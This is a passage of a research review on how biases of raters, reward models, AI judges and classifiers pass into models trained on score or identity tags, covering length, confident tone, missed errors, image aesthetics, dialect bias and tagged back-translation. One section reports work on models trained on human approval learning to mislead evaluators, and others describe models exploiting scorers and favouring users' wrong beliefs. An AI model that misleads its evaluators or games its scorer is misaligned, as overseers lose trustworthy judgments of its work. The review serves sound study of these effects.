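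Better annotation probably explains only part of that fall in the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness. The new responses were three times as long on average. Their verbosity also varied less and their helpfulness varied more, which alone would lower the correlation. In the first dataset, each extra point of verbosity went with 0.27 extra points of helpfulness. If that had stayed the same, the correlation in the second dataset would have been 0.16. But each extra point of verbosity there went with only 0.10 extra points of helpfulness, so something else changed as well, possibly the raters, the prompts, or the value of more detail in a response that is already long.

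Even the original 0.26 isn't pure bias, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. The results from both people and reward models suggest that the preference for length varies by scorer. Developers who want to know how much their tags favor length need to measure it for the scorer they used.

### Confident tone

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some texts, the models had a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, and for others, a hidden instruction to sound unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

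The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the texts written to sound assertive. They reported more factual errors in the unsure texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. But the instructions changed more than the tone, since the unsure texts also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

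Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to changing only the tone. They took AI explanations of moral judgments and swapped in words such as "might" or "definitely". Each of 800 participants read one explanation in a randomly chosen tone. Participants reported an error in 50 percent of the hedged explanations, 47 percent of the neutral ones and 41 percent of the confident ones.

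Participants' trust in the system hardly changed with the tone, but the study was too small to show that a confident tone doesn't raise ratings. Participants who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.1 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for those who noticed it. If a confident tone keeps one more reader in ten from noticing an error, average trust should rise by only about 0.1 points, and the study's margin of error was almost twice that.

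Hedging had a much larger effect in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), in which 210 people used a worker's messages to judge whether the worker had placed the right piece in a puzzle task. They rated the moves' correctness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 78 when the message was generic, 67 when it described the piece, and 56 when it hedged.

The lower ratings were more accurate, since only 36 percent of the pieces in these puzzles were right. Hedged messages also helped people tell good moves from bad ones, and the share of wrong moves they accepted fell from 78 to 36 percent. An exploratory version that based the hedges on a measure of the worker's own uncertainty didn't have the same benefit.

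A rater who marks down hedged answers may sometimes be responding to real evidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, and unhedged answers 40 percent. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would therefore gain accuracy by preferring unhedged answers, but only a little, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

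#### Reward models and AI judges

Most reward models penalise hedging even when the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. The drop was 9 points for the DeBERTa model and 23 to 31 points for the newer ones, though the DeBERTa model started with lower accuracy. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the reward models scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one in 43 to 69 percent of cases.

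This penalty depends little on whether the reward model can answer the question. On multiple-choice maths problems, the four newer models preferred the plain version of a correct answer over 99 percent of the time, whether or not they had ranked the correct answer first. There were exceptions on other questions, such as one set of general-knowledge questions where AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 63 percent of cases.

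An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had already checked for correctness. The judges saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the response agreed with it. GPT-4o accepted 93 percent of one set of correct answers without the phrases and 74 percent with them. For the small Llama-3-8B, acceptance fell from 95 to 48 percent. GPT-4-turbo showed no such drop.

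Phrases such as "I am confident that" didn't help either, and most of the judges accepted slightly fewer correct answers with them. A model trained on tags based on these judges' scores would mainly learn to leave out its doubts when given a high tag.

Nine human raters showed almost no bias on the same task, correctly judging 87.3 percent of the plain answers and 87.0 percent of the hedged ones. They could see the reference answer, unlike the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive texts. People may therefore rely on tone mainly when checking is hard, although nine raters are too few to be sure.

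These AI judges are old by now, but tone still affects verdicts in newer tests. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how much the judges' verdicts changed. Under an ordinary judging prompt, the probability of a verdict shifted by 0.04 to 0.11. One alternative prompt reduced the shift to at most 0.02, while another raised it to between 0.08 and 0.14. The bias in a quality tag can therefore depend on the judge's prompt as well as on the model.

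### Errors that scorers miss

In the maths experiment, the four newer reward models also preferred a wrong answer in 15 to 25 percent of the comparisons with a correct solution of normal length, where length plays little part. The rate goes up when the user already believes the wrong answer. Fein and colleagues picked questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

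Human raters notice factual errors but give them little weight. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error and another group rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered ratings most, while factual errors and misreadings of the prompt lowered them much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which are easier to spot.

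The crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in responses that had been written for a different prompt, although the mismatch makes a response irrelevant but no less factual. A poor overall impression seems to affect ratings of particular qualities. The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 should therefore be read with caution, since the same people rated both. Part of it may come from raters who assumed that a response was correct because they liked it.

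The type of error matters as well. Park and colleagues planted three kinds in the explanations that their participants read, and gave the same explanations to six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Planted error | Share of people who reported an error | Range for the six AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |
| Missing step or premise | 39% | 30–68% |

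People also reported errors in 16 percent of the sound explanations, so the 39 percent figure for missing steps overstates how many they found. Missing steps were the most common error in explanations that AI models wrote without planted errors, making up 56 to 68 percent of the total. Replacing human raters with an AI judge wouldn't solve this problem, because AI models also tend to overlook missing steps.

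Better instructions can help an AI judge find errors. With a general question about errors, one judge found 31 percent of the missing steps. With a prompt that listed the types of error, it found 79 percent. It wrongly flagged 20 percent of the sound explanations with either prompt. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection to 90 percent, but the judge then also flagged half of the sound explanations, so its scores would penalise many good texts.

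#### Does training on approval hide errors?

Training a model on human approval may make its remaining errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgments determine the reward. The researchers trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer.

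Wen and colleagues mainly measured how often people accepted a wrong answer. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rate rose by 24.1 percent for the questions and 18.3 percent for the programs, while the models became no better at the tasks.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) found major bugs in the original paper's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

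The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and the original percentages are no longer good evidence for it. A high score tag can still raise the share of remaining errors that are hidden, as in the earlier worked example, because this does not require the model to get better at deception.

### Quality classifiers for web pages

Pretraining data contain far too many pages for people to grade, so developers use a cheap classifier. The educational-value tag in *Beyond URLs* came from one such classifier, which scores the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of English web pages. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, report that it learned from the grades a Llama 3 model gave to 450,000 web samples, from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). (*Beyond URLs* gives the number as 410,000.)

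The score is designed to favour educational material, which isn't necessarily true. An outdated textbook chapter might get a 5, while a correct bug report on a forum might get a 1. Educational pages may well be more accurate than the average web page, in which case the score would indirectly favour accurate pages. But the scale doesn't require the grader to check any claims, so a clear lesson with a wrong date would probably score about as high as one with the right date.

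The classifier also learns from whatever else affected the grades. If Llama 3 gives higher grades to pages with headings or a textbook tone, the classifier can learn to do the same. Llama 3 models were among the AI judges that marked down hedged answers, with a drop of 47 percentage points for the 8B model and 3 for the 70B model on the same set of correct answers. Those figures don't apply to grading web pages, which is a different task, but they are a reason to test whether tone affects the grades.

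A simple test would be to insert either factual errors or hedges into high-scoring pages, change nothing else, and run the classifier again. If hedges lowered the score more than errors did, a high-score tag would indicate a confident textbook style more than accuracy.

### Which biases a model can learn from a tag

A model can learn a rater's bias only if the bias depends on something in the training text. The raters for HelpSteer2 scored two responses in a row, so a mediocre response may have looked better after a bad one. If a model trains on each response and its tag without the other response, this effect only adds noise to the tags.

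Reward models and classifiers don't have this kind of noise, because they compute each score from the text, so the same text always gets the same score. All of their biases are therefore learnable in principle. Their tags are more consistent than tags from human ratings, and they also pass on biases more consistently. AI judges are somewhere in between. When Park and colleagues gave each explanation to an AI judge five times, it found missing steps in only 28 percent of the attempts, but it found 42 percent of the missing steps at least once.

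Some visible biases, such as those involving length and hedging words, are easier to learn than others because they depend on surface features of the response. Fein and colleagues removed most of a reward model's hedging penalty by subtracting a single pattern from its internal activity, which suggests that the penalty depends on a fairly simple feature. The same method didn't work for agreement with the user, which depends on the prompt as well as the response.

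It also didn't work for a subtler bias toward the writing style of particular language models. Scores correlated at only about 0.1 with how typical a text was of a given model, though for some models the correlation was 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A language model trained on score tags could still pick up these more complex biases, but would probably need more examples.

Missed errors are a different case, because the scorer doesn't reward them but only fails to penalise them.

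Correctness can be harder for a model to learn from scores than most of these biases. To learn that high-scoring answers about Australia tend to be correct, a model must already know something about Australia, but it can learn that they tend to be long without knowing any facts. When a model has been trained on little tagged data, a high tag may therefore change the length and tone of its answers before it makes them more accurate.

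## What models trained on score tags have been shown to inherit

A scorer's bias does harm only if a model trained on the scores learns it. To test directly whether a model does, researchers would tag the same texts twice, once with a biased scorer and once with a less biased one, and train a copy of the same model on each version. They would then prompt both copies with the top score tag and judge the answers by measures independent of both scorers, such as an answer key for correctness and a word count for length.

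The earlier example with 1,000 confident and hedged answers shows what such a test might find. Averaged over the two tones, that scorer gave a top score to 60 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose a second scorer has the same two rates but ignores tone. Both scorers then hand out 480 top scores, which keeps the comparison fair, because a rarer tag can shift a model further. If the models fit their tags, the results should be:

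| Request | Wrong answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 40% | 50% |
| Top score from the scorer that rewards confidence | 25% | 71% |
| Top score from the scorer that ignores tone | 25% | 50% |

These figures fit the weak form of the thesis. Under the strong form, tags from the scorer that rewards confidence would leave the error rate at 40 percent. If both tagged copies sounded equally confident, the bias wouldn't have passed through the tags at all.

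No experiment on language models from 2025 or 2026 seems to meet all these conditions, though a brief search could have missed one. Fein and colleagues, for example, tested the scores that reward models give, not a model trained with those scores as tags. The closest thing to a direct test comes from image generation.

### Aesthetic tags in image generation

Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) trained small image generators on 16 million captioned images for *MIRO*. These generators turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a caption. One was trained without score tags, and seven others each with tags from a different scorer. The researchers sorted each scorer's ratings into bins with equal numbers of images, so the top tag was equally common for every scorer.

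They then requested the top tag and tested the generators on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, including the number, colour and position of objects. None of the tags came from GenEval. They also used the aesthetic scorer to rate the attractiveness of images generated from a separate set of prompts.

| Source of the tags | What it rates | GenEval (out of 100) | Aesthetic score |
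|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | – | 52 | 5.18 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 33 | 6.65 |
| HPSv2 | Human preference | 56 | 5.47 |
| PickScore | Human preference | 57 | 5.16 |
| ImageReward | Human preference and fit with the text | 57 | 5.31 |
| CLIP | Fit with the text | 57 | 5.04 |
| VQAScore | Visual comprehension | 57 | 4.88 |
| SciScore | Scientific accuracy | 58 | 4.62 |

Asking for the top aesthetic score made the images more attractive by that scorer's standard but much less faithful to the prompt. On GenEval, the result for a single named object fell from 94 to 74, and for counting objects from 49 to 24. Tags from each of the other six scorers raised the overall GenEval result by 4 to 6 points. All eight generators trained on the same images, so the tags probably caused the difference.

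SciScore tags gave the best GenEval result but the least attractive images. HPSv2 tags improved both accuracy and appeal, as the weak form predicts for a scorer that rewards both.

This is direct evidence that a tag can pass on a scorer's taste at the expense of accuracy in image generators, but only indirect evidence for text. The aesthetic scorer is also meant to rate visual appeal, not details such as the number of objects, so it isn't a flawed judge of accuracy.

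The drop in the GenEval result from about 52 to 33 suggests that appeal and accuracy conflict in the training data, because a scorer that simply ignored accuracy might have left the result near 52. Perhaps the most attractive photographs have captions that describe a mood rather than the objects in the picture.

The way the researchers sampled images may exaggerate the effect. They used guidance, a technique that pushes the output toward the top tag and away from the bottom one. According to their theorem, guidance multiplies the probability of an image, beyond the ordinary effect of the top tag, by

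(chance of the top tag / chance of the bottom tag)^ω

where ω sets the strength. If ω is 2, an image that is three times as likely to get the top tag as the bottom one gains an extra factor of 9. Unlike the effect of an ordinary tag, this factor has no upper limit. A model that simply receives a top aesthetic tag might therefore lose less accuracy.

Dufour and colleagues also trained a generator with all seven tags at once. In a version that used a mix of real and machine-written captions, requesting the top value of every tag gave a GenEval result of 68 and an aesthetic score of 6.28. Lowering only the aesthetic request, from 1 to 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the GenEval result to 75 and reduced the aesthetic score to 5.24. Both tests used the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain the change. The researchers chose 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval result,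 so the 75 is probably slightly inflated.

They argue that conditioning on several scorers prevents a model from exploiting any one of them, but the seven-point loss at the highest requested aesthetic score suggests that this method only reduces the exploitation.

Selecting images by score had a similar effect to tagging. Generating 128 images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest aesthetic score lowered the GenEval result from 68 to 63, while keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score raised it to 75. This is consistent with the earlier argument that filtering and tagging pass on the same preferences.

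*How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, applied the seven-tag method to a different generator and dataset. GenEval results rose by 5 points, a smaller gain than in the original work. The paper compared using all the tags with using none, so it can't show the effect of an aesthetic tag alone.

### Language models asked for a 10

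The most informative results for text come from Zhang and colleagues, whose method trains on each preference pair twice, once with each response's score as the goal. They used both ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) and their own version to fine-tune five open models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses from 1 to 10. They then requested a 10 from the models that had learned the scores.

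The main test was AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model and reports how often the model wins. A length-controlled win rate estimates the result for responses of equal length. The table shows the change from ordinary DPO to DPO with score tags:

| Starting model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
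| Mistral-7B | 16.9 → 28.4 | 18.8 → 26.0 | +38% |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.4 → 27.6 | 21.5 → 31.2 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 → 35.9 | 28.7 → 31.2 | −2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.0 → 54.6 | 50.7 → 59.3 | +28% |
| SPPO (based on Gemma-2) | 40.6 → 66.4 | 52.8 → 61.0 | +65% |

Three of the five models wrote much longer responses with score tags, and correcting for length removes much of their raw gain. For SPPO, the tags added 26 points to the raw win rate but only 8 to the length-controlled one. Qwen2 gained almost 10 length-controlled points without writing longer responses. Requesting a 10 can therefore come with longer responses, but length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

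Zhang and colleagues also compared several methods on a sixth model, Zephyr. Its responses were 46 percent longer with their own method than with ordinary DPO. They were 28 percent longer with SteerLM and 35 percent longer with Directional Preference Alignment, two other methods that condition on scores. These results fit the idea that score tags encourage length, but they aren't conclusive, because users of those two methods can request more or less verbosity, which changes the average length.

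These results are indirect evidence of inherited length bias. GPT-4 was the only scorer in the main experiment, so the experiment doesn't compare it with a less biased scorer. UltraFeedback's high-scoring responses may also have been longer for good reasons.

When Zhang and colleagues asked their Qwen2 model for responses with scores of 10, 8 and 6, its length-controlled win rates were 31.2, 28.7 and 25.6 percent, and its raw win rates were 27.6, 25.6 and 18.9 percent. Both rates fell with the requested score, so the model does respond to it. Between 8 and 6, the raw rate fell more than the length-controlled rate, which might mean that responses also got shorter, but the comparison doesn't include their lengths.

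In the same experiment, requesting a 10 also improved a model that had never trained on score tags. Adding the request to the prompt raised the length-controlled win rate of the Qwen2 model trained with ordinary DPO from 21.5 to 24.4 percent, so the request must have had some meaning from the model's earlier training. Tag training gained 9.7 points in total, and this earlier meaning could account for up to about 3 of them. This is one result from one model, and the two effects may not simply add up.

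GPT-4 assigned the tags, and the benchmark's judges are also strong models such as GPT-4. If they all favor a confident tone, a model that inherits this bias will have a higher win rate even if its answers are no more accurate. The length correction wouldn't remove this effect.

#### Questions with known answers

For a measure that doesn't depend on an AI judge, Zhang and colleagues used six benchmarks with known answers, covering school maths, science, reasoning and common misconceptions. These are the average scores:

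| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with score tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.2 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.7 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.0 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 57.8 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

All five models improved on their starting point by 0.8 to 2.6 points. This counts against the strong form, because learning only GPT-4's taste in style would not help a model get more answers right. GPT-4's scores evidently contained some information about correctness, and the models learned some of it.

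The evidence for tags specifically is weaker. Ordinary DPO, which uses the same scores only to decide which response is better, accounts for about two thirds of the average improvement. Tags added 0.5 to 0.9 points for four models and subtracted 0.3 for Mistral. With one result per model, differences this small could be partly due to chance.

Llama's extra gain also comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama scored 56.6 on it with ordinary DPO and 63.3 with tags, while its average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model became more accurate in general.

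#### A weaker and a stronger reward model

Zhang and colleagues came closer to the ideal test by comparing two reward models as scorers, PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) and the much stronger ArmoRM (8 billion). A Llama-3 model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. Each reward model then picked the best and worst response to each prompt for training.

Ordinary DPO reached almost the same length-controlled win rate with either reward model, 41.8 percent with PairRM and 42.3 percent with ArmoRM. Adding score tags, in a simplified version that used only the better response's score as the goal, raised the win rate to 44.7 percent with PairRM and 48.7 percent with ArmoRM. The gain from tags was about twice as large with ArmoRM, the stronger scorer, as one would expect if a tag is only as informative as the score behind it.

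Using both PairRM scores from each pair raised the length-controlled win rate to 48.2 percent. The raw win rate was 5 points higher, at 53.2 percent. With ArmoRM and the simplified version of the training, the raw rate was 3 points lower than the length-controlled one. PairRM's tags may have led to longer responses, but the two versions of the training differ too much to be sure.

This comparison is also indirect evidence. Each reward model chose its own training responses, so the two sets of texts weren't the same. The reward models differed in general ability, and nobody measured how strongly each favoured length or tone. An AI judge again decided which responses were better.

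A scorer's preferences can enter the tags without any scores from that scorer. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much more probable ordinary DPO had made each of the Qwen2 model's responses. They used this increase as the response's score and trained again with tags. The length-controlled win rate reached 32.6 percent, slightly higher than with GPT-4's own scores. The DPO training had used GPT-4's preferences, so any bias in them could have passed into the new tags.

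The method's theorem can't rule out inherited bias either. It measures performance by the true reward and assumes that the preferences in the data follow that reward apart from random errors. A judge that consistently prefers long answers violates this assumption because its preferences follow a different reward.

### Toxicity tags and minority dialects

Korbak and colleagues' earlier pretraining experiments, from 2023, used a much smaller model, with 124 million parameters. When the model was trained without tags, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. When it was trained with tags and asked for "good" text, the average was 0.0011, about one thirteenth as much. Both figures are averages over 4,096 samples.

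That is strong evidence that score tags work, but it doesn't show whether the model inherited a bias, because the researchers graded the samples with the same classifier that had assigned the tags. If the classifier wrongly rates some harmless way of speaking as toxic, the model learns to avoid it when asked for "good" text. This lowers the average toxicity score, so the bias looks like part of the improvement.

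Their privacy task has the same problem. The names the detector looked for included those of places and organisations, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would probably have got a "bad" token. A model that learned to avoid such sentences would score very well on privacy, even though they reveal nobody's private details.

Korbak and colleagues used some measures that didn't come from the scorers. They estimated how far the tagged model's output distribution was from GPT-3's, and they tested the model on standard language tasks, where it did about as well as an untagged one. These measures would detect general damage, but they aren't designed to show which harmless topics or dialects a model has started to avoid.

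Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for exactly this kind of damage. They made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways:

- They fine-tuned it on comments that human annotators had labelled nontoxic.
- They used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it wrote.
- They combined its predictions with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic comments.
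- They generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic.

None of these methods trains the main model on score tags, but they all depend on the same kind of toxicity labels. The tests didn't rely on the classifier's ratings of the output.

The main test used nontoxic tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in White-Aligned English, and tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". For each group, the researchers measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so doubling it adds about 0.69 to that penalty.

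The method that adjusts the model's internal activity raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. The increase in loss per token was therefore about twice as large for the tweets that mentioned minority identities.

The gap between the dialects grew with the strength of the intervention. Before any detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest settings of the method that uses a second model, it was almost 400 times as high. A real product wouldn't use settings that extreme, but guidance strengthens the effect of a tag in a similar way, so it could also widen such gaps.

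Crowdworkers also compared how the detoxified models and the original GPT-2 continued 100 tweets. The detoxified models' continuations were worse when the tweet was in African-American English, and the largest loss was in staying on topic. Some of the damage in every group probably came from training the models on online comments and testing them on tweets, but that can't easily explain why the results differed so much between matching tweets in the two dialects.

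Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the bias. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minority groups, so a classifier can learn to associate the names of those groups with toxicity. This can happen even if every label is right. A sentence such as "My neighbour is Muslim" may get a poor score because the word "Muslim" often appears in toxic comments.

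Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, that simple interventions gave good results on automatic toxicity measures but left models worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. After strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still rated as highly toxic. A plausible reason is that the interventions had removed most of the clear cases, leaving a larger share of false alarms.

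Both studies are indirect evidence about score tags, but there are good reasons to expect the result to carry over. Tagging is similar to filtering, and Xu and colleagues predict that models with control codes, such as CTRL, will show the same biases, though they didn't test one. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity classifier was also trained on the same public collection of comments that Xu and colleagues used. The classifier's developers call that version "unbiased", so its bias may be smaller, but it could still matter because Korbak and colleagues used a strict threshold. Even a slight increase in the estimated toxicity of a dialect would give many harmless sentences the "bad" token.

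Tags may do less damage than filtering because the model still trains on the sentences a filter would remove, and it may learn to predict African-American English well under the "bad" token. It could then understand a user who writes in the dialect but avoid the dialect in its own "good" text. Korbak and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that filtering can amplify social biases, but they didn't test whether their tagged model treated dialects more fairly.

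Researchers could settle this with a direct test that takes little compute, since a model with 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards. They could train two models on the same text, one with tags from the original classifier and one with tags from a classifier trained on labels from people who know the dialect. They would set the thresholds so that both classifiers tagged the same share of sentences "good", then give each model the "good" token and compare perplexity on the matching pairs of tweets. A wider gap between the dialects in the model with the original tags would be direct evidence of inherited bias. Repeating the measurement with the "bad" token would show whether that model had failed to learn the dialect or had only learned to avoid it when given the "good" token.

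## What an identity tag separates

If developers use identity tags such as "Labeler: Anna" instead of score tags, the model learns

p(y | x, i)

which is the probability of answer y to prompt x when labeler i gives it. With enough data, a request with Anna's tag produces the kind of answer Anna would give, including her usual mistakes. How far this separates truth from bias depends on which mistakes the labelers have in common.

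### Truth, shared bias and quirks

For a question with a numerical answer, each labeler's answer is a sum of four parts:

answer of labeler i = truth + shared bias + quirk of i + noise

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each estimate the height of a tower many times. The tower is 100 metres tall, but all three rely on a brochure that includes a 10-metre antenna. Anna also tends to guess 5 metres too high and Carla 5 metres too low. The noise averages out, which leaves these typical answers:

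| Labeler | Truth | Shared bias | Quirk | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | +10 | +5 | 115 |
| Ben | 100 | +10 | 0 | 110 |
| Carla | 100 | +10 | −5 | 105 |

A model trained with identity tags can reproduce the last column. Subtracting Ben's answer from Anna's gives 5, the difference between their quirks. The truth and the shared bias both cancel out, so comparing tags can't reveal either. The three would give the same answers if the tower were 110 metres tall and the brochure were right. Measuring the tower would settle the matter, which more answers from the same people could not do.

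Adding a labeler who didn't use the brochure would partly help. If Dora measured the tower and answered 100, the labelers would no longer all share the antenna error, and the tags would show a disagreement. They still wouldn't show whether Dora or the other three were right.

Real ratings in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) show this limit. Native speakers of English marked 16.9 percent of a set of Wikipedia comments as toxic, while other raters marked 11.8 percent of them. The data show a gap of 5.1 percentage points, but not which group was closer to the truth or whether both were too strict.

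Liu and colleagues split each rater's bias into an average over all raters, the effects of group traits such as age and native language, and an individual part. They didn't have the true labels needed to measure these parts, so they used the majority vote instead. As a result, an error that nearly all raters make counts as a correct label.

### Three labelers and 100 questions

The same split applies to answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose the three labelers answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

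| Number of questions | Anna | Ben | Carla | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 10 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | same error | same error | same error | wrong |
| **Total right** | **80** | **80** | **80** | **90** |

A model that reproduces these answers is right 80 percent of the time under any of the three tags. A model trained on the same answers without tags gives the right answer a probability of two thirds on the 30 questions that one labeler got wrong. If it always picks its most probable answer, it gets 90 percent right. If it samples from its probabilities, it gets 80 percent right on average, the same as with a tag.

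The last 10 errors appear under every tag and without a tag. Nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 60 questions that all the labelers got right, because the labelers agree in both cases. All three tags give the same answer on 70 questions, and that answer is right on 60 of them, or 86 percent.

An identity tag isolates a quirk but doesn't remove it. Anna's ten errors don't affect what the model writes under Ben's tag, but a user who sets Anna's tag gets all ten. Identity tags also have no order, unlike score tags, where a 10 means better than a 5 according to the scorer. The user therefore needs a rule for choosing a tag or combining several.

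The model can repeat a person's errors on new questions only if those errors follow a pattern. If Anna always confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, the model can learn to do so under her tag. If her ten errors were random slips, the most probable answer under her tag to similar new questions would usually be correct. Her tag would then give 90 percent accuracy, because only the shared errors would remain.

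### Choosing a labeler or taking a vote

A developer could always set the tag of the most reliable labeler, but identifying that labeler requires some questions with answers the developer trusts. Suppose Anna alone is wrong on 5 questions instead of 10, and the others stay as they were. Her tag now gives 85 percent accuracy, compared with 80 for Ben's. A check on 50 questions could easily miss this, because the measured difference would have a standard error of about 5 points. Even if the check correctly identifies Anna, a model given her tag still reproduces her 5 quirks and the 10 shared errors.

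A vote across tags does better in this example. The user asks the question once under each tag and takes the most common answer, which gives 90 percent.

An untagged model's most probable answer gives the same result here, but only because each labeler supplied a third of the data. If Anna had supplied 80 percent of it, that answer would repeat all her quirks, and its accuracy would fall to 80 percent. A vote across tags gives each labeler equal weight, however much each one wrote. The vote can also work when each question had only one labeler, because if the labelers handled similar questions, the model can estimate what the other two would have said.

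With 100 labelers, voting takes 100 requests per question. Long answers rarely match word for word, so for those the user could compare individual claims or choose the response with the highest average probability across the tags. Voting also gives wrong answers when most of the labelers are inaccurate. In the example, adding more labelers with the same shared errors would never raise accuracy above 90 percent.

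### Leaving the tag empty

A user can also set no tag at all. If the training data included some untagged answers from every labeler, the model's answer is then a weighted average:

p(y | x) = Σ p(i | x) · p(y | x, i)

The weight p(i | x) is the labeler's share of the answers to such prompts, so this is equivalent to the untagged model and has the same tendency to follow whoever wrote the most. But a developer can make the empty tag more useful by tagging only the sources with known problems, so that the model imitates the other sources when no tag is given.

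The best evidence for this approach comes from machine translation. Developers need pairs of matching sentences to train a system that translates English into German, but human translations are scarce. In back-translation, they make more pairs by having another model translate human-written German sentences into English. The machine-made English becomes the input and the original German the output. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that such pairs teach the system the biases of machine translation as well as good German. They put a reserved token before every machine-made input and left the human translations untagged.

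The table gives the translations' average BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The English–German systems used 24 million synthetic pairs.

| Training data | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| With untagged synthetic pairs | 33.1 | 29.2 |
| With tagged synthetic pairs | 34.8 | 34.1 |

In French, adding the synthetic pairs made results worse without the tag and better with it. Caswell and colleagues ran each French set-up only once and didn't tune it, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but tagging also gave better results than not tagging in German and Romanian.

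Users of the finished system leave the tag out. When the researchers added it on a German system trained with far more synthetic data, quality fell by 2.9 points. They also measured how often the system copied words from the input, a known fault of machine translation. The overlap between input and output was 11.4 percent in the synthetic data. In the system's own translations it was 8.9 percent without the tag and 10.7 percent with it, so the tag brought back much of the copying. Even without the tag, the overlap was higher than the 5.9 percent in the human translations. The system may still have picked up some copying from the synthetic data, although the test sentences were different texts, which could also explain the gap.

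Caswell and colleagues also tried tagging with machine translations on the output side, as the text the model learns to write, and the tag made no substantial difference. This is one brief negative result, but the quirks of labelers such as Anna are also on the output side, in the answers, so the success of tagging in back-translation may not carry over to tags on answers.

Finer tags help only if they mark a difference that matters. Giving each of the ten years of news text its own tag produced the same quality as a single tag. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a multilingual translation project, used separate tags for sentence pairs mined from existing text, back-translations from a neural system, and back-translations from an older statistical system. Its comparison suggests that tagging synthetic data by type can work better than using one tag for all of it. The two translation systems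 probably made different errors, whereas the same system translated the news from both 2012 and 2013.

Anna, Ben and Carla's scores include no clean group to leave untagged. To create one, a developer could have experts check a small set of answers, leave that set untagged, and tag the rest by labeler.

### Learning how reliable each labeler is

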